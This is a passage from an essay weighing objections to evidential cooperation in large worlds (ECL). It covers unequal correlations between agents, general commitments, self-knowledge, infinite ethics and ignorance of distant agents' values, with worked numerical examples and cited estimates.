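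In the example, an agent who compromises produces 0.8 units for each type's values instead of 1 unit for her own. Let n be the number of other A-agents, and also the number of B-agents. Let d<sub>A</sub> be the amount by which her compromise raises the probability that each other A-agent compromises, and d<sub>B</sub> the corresponding amount for each B-agent. Her expected gain, by her own values, is:

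0.8 × n × d<sub>B</sub> − 0.2 × (1 + n × d<sub>A</sub>)

When n is large, the loss from her own compromise hardly matters. Compromise then benefits her only if 0.8 × d<sub>B</sub> is greater than 0.2 × d<sub>A</sub>, so the correlation with B-agents must be more than a quarter of that with A-agents. The table shows the result for a billion agents of each type when d<sub>A</sub> is 0.01.

| d<sub>B</sub> | Gain from B-agents | Loss from A-agents | Net |
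|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 8,000,000 | 2,000,000 | +6,000,000 |
| 0.003 | 2,400,000 | 2,000,000 | +400,000 |
| 0.001 | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | −1,200,000 |

In the last row, a universe with a thousand times as many agents would make the loss a thousand times larger. The usual defence of ECL, that even a tiny correlation adds up over enough agents, therefore doesn't answer this objection.

Larger gains from trade lower the threshold, which is what an agent loses by compromising divided by what the other type gains, here 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. Oesterheld's reducer of suffering, who could add either 1 unit to her own goal or 100 to other agents' goals, would face a threshold of only 1% if the agents she helped had equally good opportunities to help her. DiGiovanni's objection is strongest when the gains from trade are modest.

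In *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil reach a similar threshold with a different example. Of a million agents, 10,000 share your values. You can take $1 for your own values or divide $3 equally among all the agents. Your choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.2 percentage points if it shares your values and 0.1 points if it doesn't. Taking the dollar then brings your values about $21 in expectation, and sharing brings about $30. Sharing stops being better when your correlation with agents who don't share your values falls to roughly a third of your correlation with those who do.

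### What would make the correlations so unequal

DiGiovanni's understanding of a decision may be part of the explanation. Some defenders of ECL think of an agent as an algorithm that controls its output wherever it runs. If an A-agent and a B-agent run the same algorithm for deciding whether to compromise, their different values don't affect the connection between them. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni doubts this picture because he considers algorithms abstractions that people use to describe physical processes. He describes an evidential alternative in which an agent asks what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to do something. She also takes into account everything else she knows, including her own reasoning about the decision, as in the tickle defence.

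DiGiovanni's 2025 essay sketches a model of decision-making that makes it plausible that agents correlate more strongly with those who share their values. In a simpler model, which is not his, some influences on the A-agent's decision, such as how she reasons about probability, have nothing to do with her values and add g to her correlation with every agent. Others, such as her reluctance to divert resources from a cause she loves, come with her values and add a further v to her correlation with other A-agents only. Then d<sub>B</sub> is g and d<sub>A</sub> is g + v. Compromise stops being worthwhile when v is more than three times g, which means that influences tied to her values would have to supply over three quarters of her correlation with other A-agents.

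Two agents may follow the same argument for compromise and agree with every step, yet act differently because they have different things to give up. Agents who share values are also more likely to share an upbringing, an evolutionary history or a design. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, other branches would contain many agents very like us, but Nguyen and colleagues similarly concede that these agents may largely share our values and so have little to trade.

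On the other hand, arguments about decision theory don't mention any particular values, and in the A-and-B example the choice looks identical to both types. If an agent is mainly unsure whether those arguments are sound, g could be much larger than v. Nguyen and colleagues call the size of the ratio "highly contested" and don't estimate it, though Nguyen personally thinks it is high enough for ECL to matter. DiGiovanni's objection stands because nobody has shown whether the ratio is above or below the threshold.

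### Committing to a general policy

Real agents also have different options, and nothing marks which option is the compromise. They can even disagree about what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a distant agent can give you $1 at no cost to itself. You might see giving it as the agent's default, while the agent sees withholding it as the default. You would then disagree about how much each of you had given up.

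Nguyen and Aldred suggest that agents can get around this with a more abstract choice, each committing to do its best from then on for the combined values of all the agents with whom it practises ECL. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* makes a similar point about resolutions such as avoiding actions that do great harm by other agents' values. A distant agent's version of such a resolution is easier to identify than its equivalent of a particular donation or vote. A general commitment might also make the correlations more equal, because it depends less on one's own values.

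The suggestion relies on three hopes that Nguyen and Aldred state: that the commitment occurs naturally to many different agents, that it is possible to make, and that the agents are in reasonably similar situations when they consider it. A commenter on their list doubts that people can make it. If you later have a chance to do something much better for a broad range of values than for your own, and you decide afresh, your choice is evidence about agents in that concrete situation, not about everyone who once considered a general commitment. You could try to bind your future self by, for example, joining a community with different values. But that decision is much more personal, so a distant agent is less likely to share it, and you might not be able to undo it if the argument for ECL turned out to be confused.

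The commenter's doubt seems justified for humans, who often fail to keep even simple resolutions. It applies less to an agent that can rewrite its own decision rule. Nguyen and Aldred also mention an unpublished argument that agents' options differ enough to make ECL irrelevant. Their best guess is that these differences reduce ECL's value but don't eliminate it.

### Learning about oneself and about others

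Most agents have probably never thought about acausal cooperation. A person who compromises out of ordinary good nature may learn something about the huge number of agents with similar temperaments. If she compromises because the argument for ECL persuaded her, her choice is mainly evidence about the few who have considered that argument.

The rarity of agents who have considered ECL does little, by itself, to weaken the case for compromise. If only one in a million has, the billion agents of each type are reduced to a thousand. If d<sub>A</sub> is 0.01 and d<sub>B</sub> is 0.003, the A-agent expects to gain 2.4 from B-agents and lose 2.2, including the loss from her own compromise, for a net gain of 0.2. In a larger universe, the loss from her own compromise would again be negligible.

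Self-knowledge can do more harm, because it may remove one kind of correlation and leave the other. With those same figures, g is 0.003 and v is 0.007. Suppose the A-agent learns nothing new about the B-agents, but examines her own reasoning and finds that she accepts the general case for compromise. Agents who reason as she does will accept it too, whatever she does next, so her final choice is weaker evidence about them. If g falls to 0.001 and v stays at 0.007, the ratio of the correlations falls from 0.3 to 0.125. With a billion agents of each type, an expected gain of 400,000 becomes an expected loss of 800,000.

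Nguyen and Aldred consider distant superintelligences that already know everything about us, including what we will do. They see our actions as fixed, so their own choices give them no evidence about ours, and they have no evidential reason to help us. A comment on the same list contrasts this with acausal trade, where learning more about a partner usually helps.

Nguyen and Aldred suggest that updatelessness might help, since an updateless agent wouldn't let such knowledge change its policy. They also suggest that agents might need to commit to ECL early, or decide when to stop learning about other civilizations. An evidential agent that expects to lose a useful correlation has reason to commit beforehand. But if it has already learned too much, it has no reason, given its present probabilities, to act as if it hadn't. The objection therefore remains for ordinary evidential agents who have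 thought about the matter for a while, who are probably also the most likely to have heard of ECL.

### How much of the influence an agent can use

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "acausal influence" for whatever makes a similar agent more likely to cooperate when you do. They think an agent can probably use only a small fraction of its total influence. Agents who practise ECL may fall into clusters that reason in different ways, so each agent's choice is evidence only about others in its own cluster.

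Influence can also run in only one direction. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice. They think Alice should help Charlie, although she has no influence over him. If her rule is to help whoever influences her, Bob is likely to follow the same rule and help her.

They set aside an agent's influence over exact copies of itself because copies share its values, which they take to mean that this influence doesn't affect what the agent should do. That conflicts with the example of the million agents, where most of the payoff from taking the dollar comes from other agents with your values taking it too. Influence over copies matters a great deal because it increases what an agent gives up by compromising.

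Another worry is that ECL resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Nguyen and Aldred answer with Oesterheld's comparison to the box of balls, which works as long as your chances of influencing different agents are somewhat independent. They think ECL would resemble a mugging only if you had a small chance of influencing everyone and otherwise influenced nobody. They consider this unlikely unless you are already very confident in causal decision theory.

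This answers the objection about tiny probabilities. But doubt about the ratio of correlations, like doubt about whether there is any correlation, applies to all the agents at once, so adding more of them doesn't reduce it. Suppose the A-agent thinks d<sub>B</sub> is equally likely to be 0.003 or 0.001, with d<sub>A</sub> at 0.01. Compromise is then equally likely to gain 400,000 or lose 1,200,000, an expected loss of 400,000. Neither probability is tiny, so this isn't a Pascal's mugging, but she should still decline.

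### Sums in an infinite universe

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many copies of you. A policy that gains each copy $1 would then produce an infinite total gain for your values, and so would a policy that gains each copy $10. In the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, the two totals are the same size, so an agent who compared only totals would have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

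Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid this result, and Nguyen and Aldred point to three that would make the larger gain better:

- Compare the policies over larger and larger regions of space, the approach that MacAskill and colleagues considered for their wager.
- Give each agent a weight that depends on the length of the computer program needed to pick it out, with longer programs getting less weight, so that the total can be finite. The weights depend on which programming language one uses. Holden Karnofsky, who calls this choice arbitrary, still considers the approach the best contender.
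- Use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored this approach.

Nguyen and Aldred accept that no existing theory of infinite ethics is fully satisfactory. Their main reply is that infinite ethics is "everyone's problem", since anyone who cares about the whole of an infinite universe has to compare infinite amounts of good. That is mostly right, but they note an exception: Bostrom discussed a causal approach, in which an agent considers only the changes it causes. This approach would let most people carry on as before, but it would exclude the acausal benefits that ECL relies on.

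Unequal correlations remain a problem for ECL even under the more favourable theories. If an A-agent compares larger and larger regions that contain equal numbers of both types, the gain per pair of agents approaches 0.8 × d<sub>B</sub> − 0.2 × d<sub>A</sub>. With d<sub>B</sub> = 0.003 and d<sub>A</sub> = 0.01, this is 0.0004 units. The gain is positive or negative under exactly the same condition as in a large finite universe, and the only difference infinity makes is that the loss from the agent's own compromise vanishes.

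### Ignorance of what distant agents want

An agent who is sure of the correlation still has to know whom she would be helping, and with what. Oesterheld raised this problem himself. Nobody can tell, for example, whether distant agents would favour legalizing marijuana or abolishing the death penalty.

Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that this ignorance should leave people's priorities unchanged. He wrote it in 2023 and posted it later, warning that it might not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better. Buhler accepts that people should practise ECL in theory. He thinks it should change what someone does only if three conditions hold: many agents with different values make decisions correlated with hers, she can find out what those values are and how common each one is, and she knows a way to promote the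 resulting compromise that works better than pursuing her own goals. His main doubts are about the second condition.

Oesterheld hoped to learn about the values of distant agents by asking what values evolution tends to produce. This approach is useful only if the agents whose choices match yours are a representative sample of all the agents who practise ECL, and Buhler argues that they are not.

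1. If two agents' decisions are correlated, the likeliest explanation is a shared origin, such as common genes, experiences or design.
2. A shared origin also shapes what agents value.
3. So the agents correlated with you are not a fair sample, and what you know about agents in general tells you little about them.

For the first step, he imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, either against herself as she was before lunch or against a randomly chosen agent elsewhere in the universe who also accepts ECL. Most people would bet that her earlier self is the one whose choice is correlated with hers. He thinks correlation requires the two agents to have seen similar evidence and to process evidence in similar ways, as well as to accept the same decision theory. He thinks even Alice's mood, or the person who told her about ECL, could break the correlation.

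The lunch example shows only that a close relative is more likely to be correlated with Alice than a stranger is. The argument needs more than that, because there may be far more strangers than relatives. Suppose a relative has a 50% chance of being correlated with her and a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance, but there are a billion strangers for every relative. She would then have 2,000 correlated strangers for each correlated relative. Buhler's first step could still be true, but it depends on the actual probabilities and the ratio of strangers to relatives, which nobody knows.

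Buhler has a second argument, which doesn't require most correlated agents to be relatives. Any stranger who is correlated with Alice must have arrived at her way of thinking by some unusual path, and such strangers may also have unusual values. Working out those values might take simulations so detailed that they would use more resources than she could gain. If she guesses instead, Buhler thinks she is more likely to give up something for nothing than to benefit from a trade. He concludes that she should keep pursuing her original goals unless someone gives her a good reason to change.

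Nguyen and Aldred reply that we should choose actions useful to many kinds of agent. They say that even if only a narrow group of agents is correlated with us, its values might be roughly typical of evolved civilizations and their descendants. They recommend leaving the details to the future and focusing for now on taking a more pluralistic view of morality and making advanced AI systems cooperative toward other values. Nguyen and colleagues add that some guesses about distant agents are fairly safe, for example that agents who think about ECL tend to prefer more resources to fewer.

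This is a reasonable answer to the objection that we can't know anything about distant values. It doesn't show that the benefits justify the sacrifice, since you still give something up by taking a broadly useful action if the correlated agents mostly share your own values. The reply is strongest for actions that require little sacrifice, and many people already have ordinary reasons to take those.

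A more radical form of the objection is that our choices might be correlated with events so strange to us that we can't tell whether the overall effect is good or bad. Nguyen and Aldred answer that this would be true of everything we do, including work on farm animal welfare by someone who has never heard of ECL, because the correlations would exist even if we ignored them. Their answer is sound, but it gives no reason to think that deliberately practising ECL does more good than harm.

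The list ends with guesses about how much ECL matters. Nguyen and Aldred report that Lukas Finnveden estimated that ECL strengthens the case for building AI systems that benefit other value systems by a factor of 1.5 to 10. Oesterheld told them that, for his own values, acting on ECL was worth about as much as multiplying his resources and those of correlated agents who share his values by 1.5 to 5. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that having all the answers about ECL would be worth 5–10% as much as having all the answers about alignment. He later thought two of the figures behind this guess were too low.

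None of these guesses is based on a measurement of the correlation, and the result can be very sensitive to the correlation's size. In the A-and-B example, lowering d<sub>B</sub> from 0.003 to 0.002 would turn an expected gain of 400,000 units into an expected loss of the same size.
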